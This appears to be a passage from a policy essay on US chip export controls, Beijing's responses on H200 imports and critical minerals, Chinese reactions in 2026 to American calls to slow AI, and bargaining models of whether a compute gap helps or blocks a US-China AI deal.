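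Beijing announced its rare-earth controls of October 2025 ten days after Washington had greatly expanded its own controls, though the essay also presents them as a sign that Beijing would not follow Trump's lead in relaxing restrictions. When Trump and Xi met in Busan at the end of that month, each side agreed to suspend its latest measures for a year, and in November China also suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. Beijing was therefore willing to ease its trade retaliation, but it did not loosen its instructions to chip buyers in the same way.

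### The H200 opening

Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow H200 sales was a much larger concession, but it produced very few sales for more than half a year. Washington approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com. Each could buy up to 75,000 chips, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told Congress in July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" so far. He was counting Hong Kong as well as the mainland, according to Quaggin (2026) in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.

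By then Beijing was holding up imports of Nvidia's H200 chips. That month Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, probably fewer than 200,000 in total. The officials wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for running models, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

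The first H200s reached China in August, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company was allowed up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. In late September, Stan still described Chinese customs as blocking the H200s, which was probably true of most of them.

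Nvidia's accounts show that a fair number of chips did reach China. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If these were all H200s at $30,000 each, Nvidia sold about 80,000, roughly a tenth of the 750,000 that ten companies could buy at 75,000 per company.

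The sum is hard to reconcile with the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, which would be worth about $18 billion at the same price. Nvidia may not yet have booked most of them as sales, or the 600,000 figure, which comes from two anonymous people, may be too high.

When Washington loosened the controls, Beijing did not ease its push for self-reliance, and it added import restrictions of its own. Chinese companies still wanted the chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Beijing's caution was therefore raising costs for its own developers.

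On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had no plans to resume. She gave no reason, so it is too early to attribute the halt to either government.

### The rule of November 2026

Beijing has strongly criticized the remote access rule, but its policy response has so far been mild. The day after the U.S. Commerce Department issued the rule, China's foreign ministry said that it went against "common understandings reached by the two sides" and promised to take necessary steps, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China's commerce ministry asked Washington to return to consultation and threatened countermeasures if the United States were to "insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote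 access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

Beijing could easily have retaliated. Its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was due to end on 27 November, and *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) points out that Beijing could have restored the ban by letting the suspension lapse. Stan also describes an unwritten bargain behind the trade truce, in which Washington holds off on new technology restrictions and China keeps critical minerals flowing. Beijing could reasonably have said that Washington had broken that bargain.

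Eight days after the rule came out, the commerce ministry extended its suspension of the export ban until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The ministry had imposed that ban in December 2024, one day after Washington tightened its controls. The extension suggests that tightening does not always provoke Beijing to retaliate.

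The trade truce probably explains much of the difference. Analysts quoted in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) think the extension roughly follows the truce's timetable. In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility."

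But the new suspension lasts two months, whereas the previous one lasted a year. It expires eight days after the American comment period on the rule closes, though the timing may be a coincidence. China has also kept its ban on exports to American military users. Beijing can retaliate without announcing it, for example by processing licences slowly. American officials were already complaining in November that rare-earth magnets were arriving late.

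### Open models and American containment

Jin and colleagues looked for a response among programmers rather than officials. They used records from GitHub, a code-sharing website, to count how often people copied a project into their own account to use or change it ("forking"). They examined four American steps: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which subsidised chip factories in the United States, and the chip controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. For each step, they compared forking in the surrounding weeks with forking in the week just before it.

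Around these steps, forks of projects related to large language models rose by 0.143 per project per week among programmers the study associates with China, and by 0.012 among those it associates with the United States. The estimate of China's extra response is the difference between the two:

0.143 − 0.012 = 0.131

That is about one extra fork per project every seven or eight weeks. Jin and colleagues also subtracted the equivalent difference for projects unrelated to language models, in case Chinese programmers had become more active on GitHub overall. The divergence was largest around the export controls.

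They also found that Chinese researchers, compared with American ones, published more papers after 2022 on doing AI with less compute, for example by compressing models or running them on phones. Open Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek spread widely among programmers and scientists in both countries, though American patents hardly ever mention them.

The study separates Chinese programmers from American ones crudely, by time of day. It assigns forks made before 6 pm to China and later ones to the United States. GitHub records events in Universal Time, so if the study kept those times, its Chinese window runs from 8 am to 2 am in Beijing, which also covers Europe's entire working day and the morning in New York. This window is three times as long as the American one, so a worldwide rise in forking would appear mostly as a Chinese rise. The measured Chinese increase was about twelve times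 the American one, so the length of the window probably does not explain all of it, but many of these programmers may not have been in China.

Other events also overlap with the American ones. DeepSeek released its V3 model, free for anyone to copy, less than four weeks after the December 2024 controls, and programmers would have been interested in it even without a trade dispute. The figures on research papers can also mislead, because they show the number of Chinese papers on a topic minus the number of American ones. That gap widens whenever China publishes more AI papers of every kind, even if the share on efficiency stays the same.

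Jin and colleagues claim only that containment is "associated with" the rise of open AI in China. They report that Chinese policy encouraged open and collaborative innovation as early as 2015. All four American steps were meant to strengthen the United States against China, and none loosened a restriction, so the study cannot show whether the effect reverses when pressure falls.

The sequence still matters for restraint because, if scarce chips make open models more valuable to Chinese companies, a government that wanted to delay the release of a dangerous model would be asking them to give up more. But companies that are behind have commercial reasons to give models away even without a chip shortage, since free models attract users who might otherwise choose a better-known competitor.

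### Whether the controls created, accelerated or justified the drive

China's drive for self-reliance began before the controls. By the end of 2018, China already had a plan, a fund and its main AI chip. Earlier American pressure did not create the drive either, since Made in China 2025 came three years before the ZTE ban.

The controls probably accelerated China's shift to domestic chips, judging mainly by what happened to companies. Years of official targets had not persuaded Chinese AI developers to give up Nvidia. Once Washington had banned one Nvidia chip after another, buying Huawei chips made sense despite their worse software, and Huawei gained customers who could help it improve. I would not put a number on the acceleration, because we can't know what China would have done if it had kept its access to Nvidia.

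Officials also found the controls useful for justifying their support of domestic chipmakers. Telling Alibaba to buy inferior Chinese chips looks prudent rather than protectionist when a foreign government may cut off the better ones. This could explain why officials kept discouraging purchases of American chips after Washington loosened the rules. Beijing backed its solar and electric car makers without facing such controls, so some of this policy would surely have existed anyway.

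The controls probably both accelerated China's chip policy and gave Beijing a justification for it. Neither effect means that Beijing became more determined to reach the AI frontier first. It kept Nvidia's H200s out to help its own chip industry, which slowed Chinese developers' AI training.

### Why Beijing would refuse chips it needs

The obvious explanation for the refusal is distrust, since Washington could withdraw the chips again. If so, the controls hardened Chinese policy, and it stayed that way after Washington loosened them.

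Beijing would make the same refusal if it wanted to protect Huawei, because each Nvidia chip that runs a Chinese company's models takes business from a Chinese supplier. The July 2026 instructions fit this motive especially well, because Beijing was prepared to allow some H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, while steering the work of running models to Chinese suppliers.

Beijing may also have been holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips or for relief from the controls on chipmaking machines, which matter more to its long-term plans. The terms of sale were unattractive too, since they required testing in American laboratories and screening of remote users.

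Distrust, protectionism and bargaining would all keep imports low, so the lack of orders in early 2026 cannot show which mattered most. Their effects would differ if Washington kept the controls loose. Distrust should fade slowly if Washington keeps its word. Protectionism would continue until Chinese chips could compete, while a bargaining position could change as soon as Washington made a better offer.

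### A concession that Washington can withdraw

The H20 and H200 decisions gave Beijing little reason to change a policy that takes ten years to pay off. Suppose that q is the chance in any year that Washington cuts off supply, L is what a cut-off would cost China if it had no industry of its own, and c is the yearly cost of maintaining that industry, including the better foreign chips it gives up. Maintaining it is worthwhile when

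qL > c

Suppose, for illustration, that L is 100 and c is 10. Beijing should then keep refusing foreign chips if it thinks a cut-off is more than 10% likely each year. An offer of H200s makes refusing more expensive, and if it raises c to 30, the threshold rises to 30%. But three times between October 2022 and April 2025, Washington cut off the best AI chips that Chinese companies could legally buy, so a cautious planner would put q, the yearly probability of a cut-off, well above either threshold.

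Tightening changes both the supply of chips and Beijing's expectations, while a loosening that Washington can revoke mainly changes the supply. So Beijing's failure to relax its chip policy after Washington agreed to allow H200 sales is weak evidence about how it would respond to relief it believed would last, such as a long-term agreement that a new president could not easily abandon. Washington has not offered such relief, and it restricted rented chips less than a year after agreeing to the H200 sales.

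## How Beijing answered calls to slow down and offers to talk

Beijing's handling of foreign chips is only indirect evidence of whether it would ever slow AI. More direct evidence came in the autumn of 2026, when Chinese officials, newspapers and scientists responded to American executives' calls for a slowdown. Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September asked the industry to slow down and also asked Washington to tighten the chip controls, so a Chinese critic could object to the tighter controls without opposing a slowdown.

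### The two ministries

Stan reported that China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony in AI. But the ministry had used almost the same words on 9 September, three days before the essay appeared, so the quotation probably comes from that statement. In it, the ministry was responding to three American security agencies that had accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation.

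The ministry's spokesperson called the accusation groundless and said the United States wanted a "computing power monopoly", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). In Xinhua's longer Chinese text, the spokesperson also complained that American security agencies were serving the interests of individual companies and that some American AI companies wrote sweeping regional bans into their user agreements. Compute was one of several grievances, and slowing AI did not come up.

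In the same statement, the spokesperson said that the two presidents had already agreed to an AI dialogue between their governments, and that China was willing to hold "constructive and professional discussions". The spokesperson then threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a reason to suppress Chinese AI companies.

The foreign ministry responded to the essay on 14 September. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's English version, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). English readers could easily conclude from this wording that Beijing thinks the dangers of AI are made up.

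The Chinese wording is less clear. Guo objected to people spreading "threat narratives", and he may have meant narratives about a threat from China. According to the Russian news agency Sputnik, the reporter's question had combined the call for a slowdown with the claim that China's strength in AI could endanger American national security. The Associated Press seems to have understood Guo this way too, since its report, ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), describes him as responding to a call to curb China. Guo did not mention chips or say whether China would slow down.

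### The Global Times and its experts

The Global Times, a nationalist tabloid that belongs to the Communist Party's main newspaper, was much blunter. In an editorial, it called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said Amodei really wanted to curb Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Its objection covered both chips and American dominance. But it also warned that shutting China out would increase the "risks of loss of control" over AI, the danger Amodei was writing about.

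According to a news report in the same paper, which People's Daily republished, the essay mentions China twelve times. The report also quoted Amodei's prediction that his measures would slow China enough "to widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". That prediction probably explains more of the Chinese anger than anything he wrote about safety. Xiang Ligang's complaint that Amodei wanted both China's cooperation and tighter chip controls appeared in the same report.

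Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said technology companies benefit financially in the short term from making AI look more powerful and dangerous than it is. Once people believe a technology will decide the future of civilisation, he said, they treat the company that makes it as "strategic infrastructure", and its valuation rises. Liu still thought people should take the long-term risks seriously.

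Two days later the paper went further in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), which quoted three experts who thought that Amodei and his American opponents all wanted to protect American dominance. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, had just said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. In the experts' view, Johnson was protecting American dominance by refusing to stop, and Amodei by asking others to stop. This accusation is very hard to disprove because it applies whether Americans call for a slowdown or reject one.

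Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, came closest to rejecting the slowdown itself. "No company will actually slow down," he said, because each wants the others to slow down while it keeps going. His prediction about American companies could hold even if slowing down were a good idea. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the safety argument a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge. Qi supported this with a figure from Stanford University's AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. A leader with so small a margin would have a motive to halt the competition.

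The paper acknowledged that AI poses real dangers. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) cited experts who said that even the winner of an AI race could not escape its risks. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (Global Times, 2026) accepted that some safety concerns were legitimate, but pointed out that the companies calling for a slowdown were still adding computing power, releasing models and preparing to sell shares. This objection is fair, and American critics had made much the same one.

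The Chinese objections in September mostly concerned American motives. The editorial writers and Xiang cited chips as part of their case, but hardly anyone discussed whether a slowdown binding both countries would be good for China. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his plan was what to do if China did not slow down, and Beijing did not give him a clear answer to that.

### The Hong Kong forum

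A more direct refusal came on 2 December, at a forum on AI governance that three universities held in Hong Kong. Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI had each published an essay on the pace of AI two days before, and Altman had said that his company was slowing its internal work "at a real competitive cost".

Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy, said "development is paramount" and did not want restrictions that held AI back "simply because of one concern or another". The South China Morning Post reported his remarks on 3 December, and Faisal (2026) repeated them in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*. International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026) and Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* gave similar accounts on the same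 day as the Post and may have relied on it, so these articles should not count as several independent sources. Kanchwala's headline also calls the speakers "Chinese Leaders", although they were scientists and advisers.

Gao is still worth listening to. He lectured China's top leaders in the Politburo on AI in 2018, and he runs a state laboratory that trains large models, so a cap on training would affect his own work.

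Despite his refusal, Gao would restrict systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives. Read narrowly, this exception covers only a model that has already gone wrong. But much of the discussion in Hong Kong was about recursive self-improvement, which is also Amodei's main reason for slowing down. If Gao's exception covers a system that redesigns itself, he and Amodei disagree less than the headlines suggest. The published remarks do not make clear how he would apply the exception.

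Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, thought that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, rather than a handful of company chiefs. He wanted governments to treat AI like civil aviation, with strict safety rules and plenty of room for innovation. Aviation regulators must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers, and they can ground whole fleets when something goes wrong. China was the first country to ground Boeing's 737 MAX in 2019 and one of the last to let it fly again. An AI regulator with those powers could slow a developer considerably, even though Gong presented his idea as an alternative to slowing down.

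Xue Lan, the Tsinghua dean who moderated the discussion, was more worried. He warned that the companies building the leading models might not know in advance when a model would break through the limits they had set. If he is right, regulators cannot wait for evidence of danger in the way Gong suggested, and Gao's exception would be hard to apply in time.

The report of the forum by Xinhua, China's state news agency, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (Xie, 2026), leaves out the dispute. It covers the opening speeches, in which university and government officials spoke about legal frameworks for AI and Hong Kong's role as a bridge between China and the world. The omission is some evidence that Beijing did not want to announce that China would never slow down, but it is weak evidence because news agencies often cover only the formal part of a conference.

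In the published accounts, neither Gao nor Gong mentioned chips, although Washington had extended its controls to rented compute two weeks earlier. Their arguments did not depend on the controls. This suggests that some of China's resistance to slowing down comes from a belief in development that the controls did not create.

### What the two governments agreed

Beijing has been more cooperative in its actions than in its official statements. Fifteen days after Washington tightened the controls in October 2023, China joined the United States and others in acknowledging, in the Bletchley Declaration, that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Two weeks later, Presidents Biden and Xi met in California and agreed to hold government talks on AI.

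Those talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who later moved to Anthropic, helped lead the American delegation. The governments published no joint statement. In their separate accounts, the Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had protested against American restrictions on their AI industry. American officials had said beforehand that those restrictions were not negotiable. No second round took place before Biden left office.

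The export controls had clearly come up in the talks, and they may have used up time and goodwill. But the presidential election also made a second round less likely, since Beijing could not know whether the next administration would keep any promise.

The most definite result so far came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, and China joined in only after two years of chip controls. Both governments gave up little by making the promise, because neither was known to want a machine to launch its missiles. Neither gained a way to check that the other was keeping it. Washington tightened the chip controls again sixteen days later.

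The presidents took up AI again in May 2026, when Donald Trump visited Beijing. On the flight home he told reporters that the two countries had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", according to a report carried by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. He was vague about what they would be, calling them only the standard kind that people often discuss. Nvidia's H200 came up on the same visit, and Trump said China had chosen not to buy it. The evidence here for the guardrails discussion is Trump's own account, but the chip dispute clearly did not keep AI safety off the agenda.

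The agreement to hold an AI dialogue is better supported, because both governments have confirmed it. China's commerce ministry referred to it on 9 September, and the United States announced the dialogue after Xi visited Washington later that month, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Preparations had not been smooth, and in mid-September Beijing was still asking what the talks would cover and who would attend.

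In September, the United States also announced a channel for the two governments to warn each other of AI incidents. It is unclear whether the channel was working by the end of the year. *AI Chip Dispute And Expiring Trade Truce Cloud Trump's Shenzhen Summit* (Scott, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that listed a direct incident channel among the proposals under consideration in November. Either the September agreement still lacked practical arrangements or the governments were discussing something more ambitious. In his second essay, however, Amodei treated the channel as already set up.

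The Shenzhen summit is the hardest test of whether talks can continue despite the controls. Beijing went ahead with it three days after Washington issued its remote access rule. AI was on the agenda, as people briefed on the preparations had told reporters, and the proposals included joint testing of advanced models.

The talks produced little. Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. That would extend the Lima commitment well beyond nuclear weapons. But according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human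 control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks included such an agreement, so for now Bessent's statement is the only basis for it.

### Chinese safety rules under the controls

Chinese regulators mostly added rules after October 2022, when they should have become more permissive if the controls had crowded out caution inside China. From August 2023, companies had to pass a security assessment before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public. An official standards committee published a framework for AI risks in September 2024, and a revision a year later put more emphasis on the loss of human control and on AI helping people make weapons. In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks and called for early warning and emergency response systems.

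Chinese companies also made voluntary commitments. In December 2024, the month Washington restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, seventeen developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, pledged to test their models for dangers and maintain safety teams. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, with thresholds that developers should not cross without stronger safeguards.

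Some evidence points the other way. Regulators softened several requirements between the draft and final versions of the 2023 chatbot rules, and exempted systems that companies do not offer to the public. The State Council left a general AI law out of its 2025 legislative plan, after including one for two years. Competition with the United States may have contributed to both decisions, though a weak economy is at least as good an explanation for the first. Anthropic has pointed out that few Chinese laboratories had published safety evaluations by 2025.

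Nobody knows what China would have done without the export controls, so this record cannot rule out that they made its regulators somewhat less strict. But it is evidence against the stronger claim that a government under technological pressure will give up on caution. Many of China's rules, however, concern what a chatbot may tell the public, including about politics, and apply when a company releases a product. None of the rules caps the compute a company may use for training, and the 2023 exemption lets a laboratory build a very powerful model as long as it keeps the model private.

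### Whose views these are

The foreign ministry clears its spokespeople's answers, so Guo's reply is reliable evidence of what Beijing wanted to say in public. He did not rule out a slowdown. But governments rarely announce their negotiating positions at press briefings, and a vague answer would suit China's leaders whether they had decided against limits or were still undecided.

The Global Times prints what the Party is content to see published, and it often goes further than Chinese diplomats do. Its editors choose the experts, so agreement among three analysts is little evidence of how common their opinion is. The Hong Kong speakers were more independent of one another, and they differed. Their differences would be surprising if the leadership had set a detailed line on slowing AI, but all three could have kept to a loose one.

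Xi's own speeches deserve the most weight, and they support both caution and development. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, he said that safeguards must improve faster as AI advances, but he also urged countries to "seize this rare, historic opportunity" to encourage open-source AI. His first principle was development through innovation. Delaying releases is politically harder than it looks, because Xi would find it awkward to order Chinese companies to hold back their open models after recommending such models to the whole world.

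### What Beijing has and has not refused

Washington has not offered a mutual bargain, so the record does not show that the controls have blocked one. Amodei cannot commit the United States to anything, and President Trump rejected the idea the weekend it appeared, saying, "Whoever wins AI wins." That remark would have lowered a Chinese leader's confidence in American restraint even without chip controls.

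Talks can survive the controls. China agreed to AI talks within a month of the October 2023 tightening, and the two presidents discussed AI safeguards three days after the November 2026 rule. The long gap between Geneva and the 2026 meetings is a reason for some caution. The talks seem to depend on whether the two presidents want a stable relationship at the time, as they did in 2026.

The governments have agreed only that a human must decide to launch a nuclear weapon, that officials should discuss AI, and perhaps that one country should warn the other when an AI system causes an incident. A developer could honour all of this and still train the largest model it could afford. Domestic rules in China and the United States are similarly narrow. The United States has more chips and also refuses to limit capability, so a chip shortage cannot fully explain China's refusal. Narrow measures require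 little sacrifice or trust, whereas a country that limits capability loses a great deal if the other side cheats.

The controls could still do damage at that point by making Beijing suspect that any limit is meant to keep China second. The Chinese complaints of September show that anyone who wants to invoke that suspicion can do so. Joint testing of advanced models, which the two governments reportedly considered before Shenzhen, would be a first step towards finding out how strong the suspicion is. Each side would have to let the other learn something about its best systems, and together they would have to decide what happens when a model fails.

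## When a compute gap helps a mutual bargain and when it blocks one

Neither Washington nor Beijing has offered the other a binding limit on frontier AI, so there is no direct evidence of how the chip controls would affect the terms of one. A simple model from the study of war can at least show what would matter. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) asks why governments fight at all, given that fighting destroys things both of them want.

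Fearon's example has two people bargaining over $100. Each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth $30 to each on average. Any split that gives each of them more than $30 is better for both than a fight, so the cost of fighting creates room for a deal. Fearon thought rational governments fail to reach such a deal for two main reasons. Each may have an incentive to misrepresent what it knows about its strength, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal.

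### A model of an AI bargain

In an AI race, a disaster caused by haste takes the place of the cost of fighting. The adaptation below is an illustration with invented numbers.

Let the total value of advanced AI to the two countries be 1, and suppose that the winner of a race takes all of it. Let p be China's chance of winning, s China's share of the value under a deal, and r the loss that each country expects from a racing disaster, as a fraction of the total value. Assume that a deal removes this danger. If the countries race, China can expect p − r and the United States 1 − p − r. China therefore accepts a deal if

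s ≥ p − r

The United States would keep 1 − s, which is at least as good as racing if

s ≤ p + r

Both countries accept any share between p − r and p + r, a range 2r wide.

| Beijing's estimate of p | Washington's estimate of p | r | Shares for China that both accept | Do equal terms (s = 0.5) work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.3 | No |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.35 to 0.55 | Yes |
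| 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.1 | None | No |
| 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 to 0.4 | No |

Equal terms work when both governments think China has a 45% chance of winning the race, but if both put it at 20%, Washington would rather race. If Beijing thinks 45% and Washington thinks 20%, no deal is possible, because Beijing wants a share of at least 0.35 and Washington will give at most 0.3. Doubling the danger to 0.2 makes a deal possible, though not an equal one. A deal exists only if Beijing's estimate of China's chance (p) exceeds Washington's by no more than the sum of their estimates of the danger (r).

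A deal that removes only part of the danger creates less room for a bargain, because only the part it removes counts towards r. An agreement to test models while both countries train as they like might therefore be worth very little to either.

### What the controls change

Suppose the controls cut China's chance from 0.45 to 0.2 and both governments know it. The range moves from 0.35–0.55 down to 0.1–0.3 but stays just as wide. China would accept worse terms and Washington would insist on them, so the compute gap would get the United States a better deal without making a deal more likely.

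The earlier example, in which a chip shortage made Beijing readier to show restraint, held the terms of the deal fixed. Here Washington demands more as China weakens, which is why the two cases seem to contradict each other. A chip shortage helps a bargain only if Washington does not use all of the advantage it gains.

The controls could still block a deal by making the two governments disagree about p. An American official who counts chips sees China as years behind, while a Chinese official who reads benchmark scores sees it as months behind and building its own factories. Both have evidence, so in principle each should treat the other's confidence as a sign that its own estimate may be wrong. But Fearon knew of no clear case in an international crisis where leaders had revised their estimate of an opponent's military strength in this way, although they often revised their view of its resolve.

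Export controls could also narrow the range by making Beijing doubt the danger. If Chinese leaders came to see American warnings as a pretext for containment, their r might fall from 0.1 to 0.02. With p at 0.45, the range would shrink to 0.43–0.55, and a fairly small disagreement about who was winning would then eliminate it. There is little evidence that senior officials have reacted this way.

Washington's r may be the bigger problem. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that within days of Amodei's September essay, Trump had called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China, and Chinese state media had called it containment. If these statements reflect what the two governments believe, both put r close to zero, and no compute gap would produce a deal.

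### Leverage or equal limits

Some supporters of the controls want a pause in AI development and see the controls as a way to get it. They argue that Beijing will agree to a mutual limit only if it would otherwise be losing the race. They therefore think Washington should give up the controls only as part of a treaty, much as governments scrap weapons under an arms agreement. They add that the controls have already done their diplomatic damage, so easing them early would give away the advantage without winning back much trust.

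Their critics reply that the United States has plenty of other leverage over China but is short of trust. They think withdrawing a hostile measure restores some trust, though not as much as there would have been without the measure.

A more basic objection is that China will accept only equal limits. In the model, this means that Beijing refuses any share below 0.5, however poor its chances. A deal then needs Washington's p + r to reach 0.5. If China's chance is 0.45, an American r of 0.05 is enough, but if the controls have reduced China's chance to 0.2, the American r must be 0.3. On this view the controls only hinder a bargain, because they don't lower the share Beijing demands and they make Washington less willing to grant it.

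Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, start from much the same premise but reach a different conclusion. Responding to the September calls for a slowdown and the incidents behind them, they argue that China will not sign a pacing deal that leaves it permanently second, so the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual one. Chips are the obvious means of throttling. Their subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", suggests that Washington would give up holding China back in exchange for both countries slowing down.

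This differs from Amodei's plan, in which Washington keeps the controls even if China cooperates. A threat gives Beijing a reason to agree only if agreeing removes the threat. Since Washington has already imposed many of the controls it could threaten, it would have to promise to ease them or keep something harsher in reserve.

In the model, the threat of throttling gives Beijing a strong reason to accept a deal. If throttling would leave China with a 20% chance and r is 0.1, China should accept any deal worth more than 0.1, so equal terms would be very attractive. But Washington would do better by throttling China than by granting it equality, unless American leaders put their own r at 0.3 or more. The offer would be much more convincing from a government that was frightened of AI than from one that had just called the slowdown a conspiracy.

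The premise that a deal requires equality may also be too strong. Japan accepted a smaller battleship fleet in 1922, and China signed the nuclear test ban in 1996 as the weaker power. Beijing's main objection is probably to being behind permanently, so it might accept a deal that began with China behind but let it catch up by a known date. That provision would make it harder to win support for the deal in Washington.

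### Why a close race might favour a truce

In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argued that a close race is the best time to stop, although many Americans had concluded from DeepSeek's success in early 2025 that the United States had to race harder. They compare the AI race to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner with a 9.5-mile head start might reasonably run, but two runners at the starting line should agree to cancel the race.

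The argument depends on risk aversion, which the model has so far left out. Suppose each country values a share x of AI's benefits at √x, so that a certain half is worth more to it than an even chance of everything. Ignore the danger of disaster for the moment. China would then take any certain share of at least p² over racing, and the United States any share of at least (1 − p)². The room for a deal is what remains:

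1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p)

The bargaining range is 0.32 wide when China's chance of winning is 20% and 0.5 wide when the race is even. So if both governments are averse to risk, controls that weaken China narrow the range as well as shift it.

Goldstein and Salib also argue that if AI speeds up its own development, each advance may be worth more than the last, so a country with a long lead has the most reason to keep developing AI. A wider compute gap could therefore make Washington less interested in a truce, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use the American lead to slow down.

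Still, a close race is also dangerous, because each side can hope to win it with a short sprint, and companies skip safety tests when a rival is weeks behind. This raises r, which widens the range of possible deals but also makes the outcome worse if talks fail.

One proposed alternative to racing is a joint laboratory with one American and one Chinese chief executive and equal control. It would have to stay at the frontier, or each country would suspect the other of doing better work in secret. Washington would have to give the laboratory, and therefore China, the chips it now withholds.

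### The gap that is neither too small nor too large

In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Stafford and Trager (2022) found that a race can be avoided only when the gap is in a middle range. In their game, two countries decide in each period whether to do research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both. At a point neither can predict, a discovery turns out to be transformative AI, which gives the country that finds it a lasting advantage.

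The leader can offer a deal in which the laggard stops its research and the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

When ordinary advances in AI bring small benefits, a large gap prevents a race because a laggard with little hope of winning has no reason to continue. Stafford and Trager call this the "Hopeless Laggard" effect. When ordinary advances are more valuable, the laggard keeps going however far behind it is. The leader will then share its discoveries only if the laggard is close enough to threaten it, and the laggard will stop only if it is too far behind to have a good chance of winning. They call this the "Goldilocks" effect.

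In one example, research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery in each period, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being transformative AI. The deal works only when the gap is exactly two discoveries. If the gap is one, the laggard prefers to race, and if it is three or more, the leader does.

The Goldilocks case, in which a bargain requires a gap that is neither too small nor too large, looks closer to the present rivalry, since ordinary AI is already valuable to Chinese companies whether or not they reach the frontier first. If so, the controls could move the gap into that range or out of it. Nobody knows how to convert two discoveries into months or chips, so the draft can't show whether Washington should widen or narrow the gap. According to the draft, no gap allows a bargain if the benefits of ordinary AI are high enough.

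The draft's more useful point is that the leader should offer technology rather than money. If it offers money, the laggard falls further behind each year, until the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it may refuse from the start. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its word. By the same reasoning, a steady supply of chips or older models would be worth more to Beijing than a promise of money because it would keep China able to resume the race, and Washington would dislike it for the same reason.

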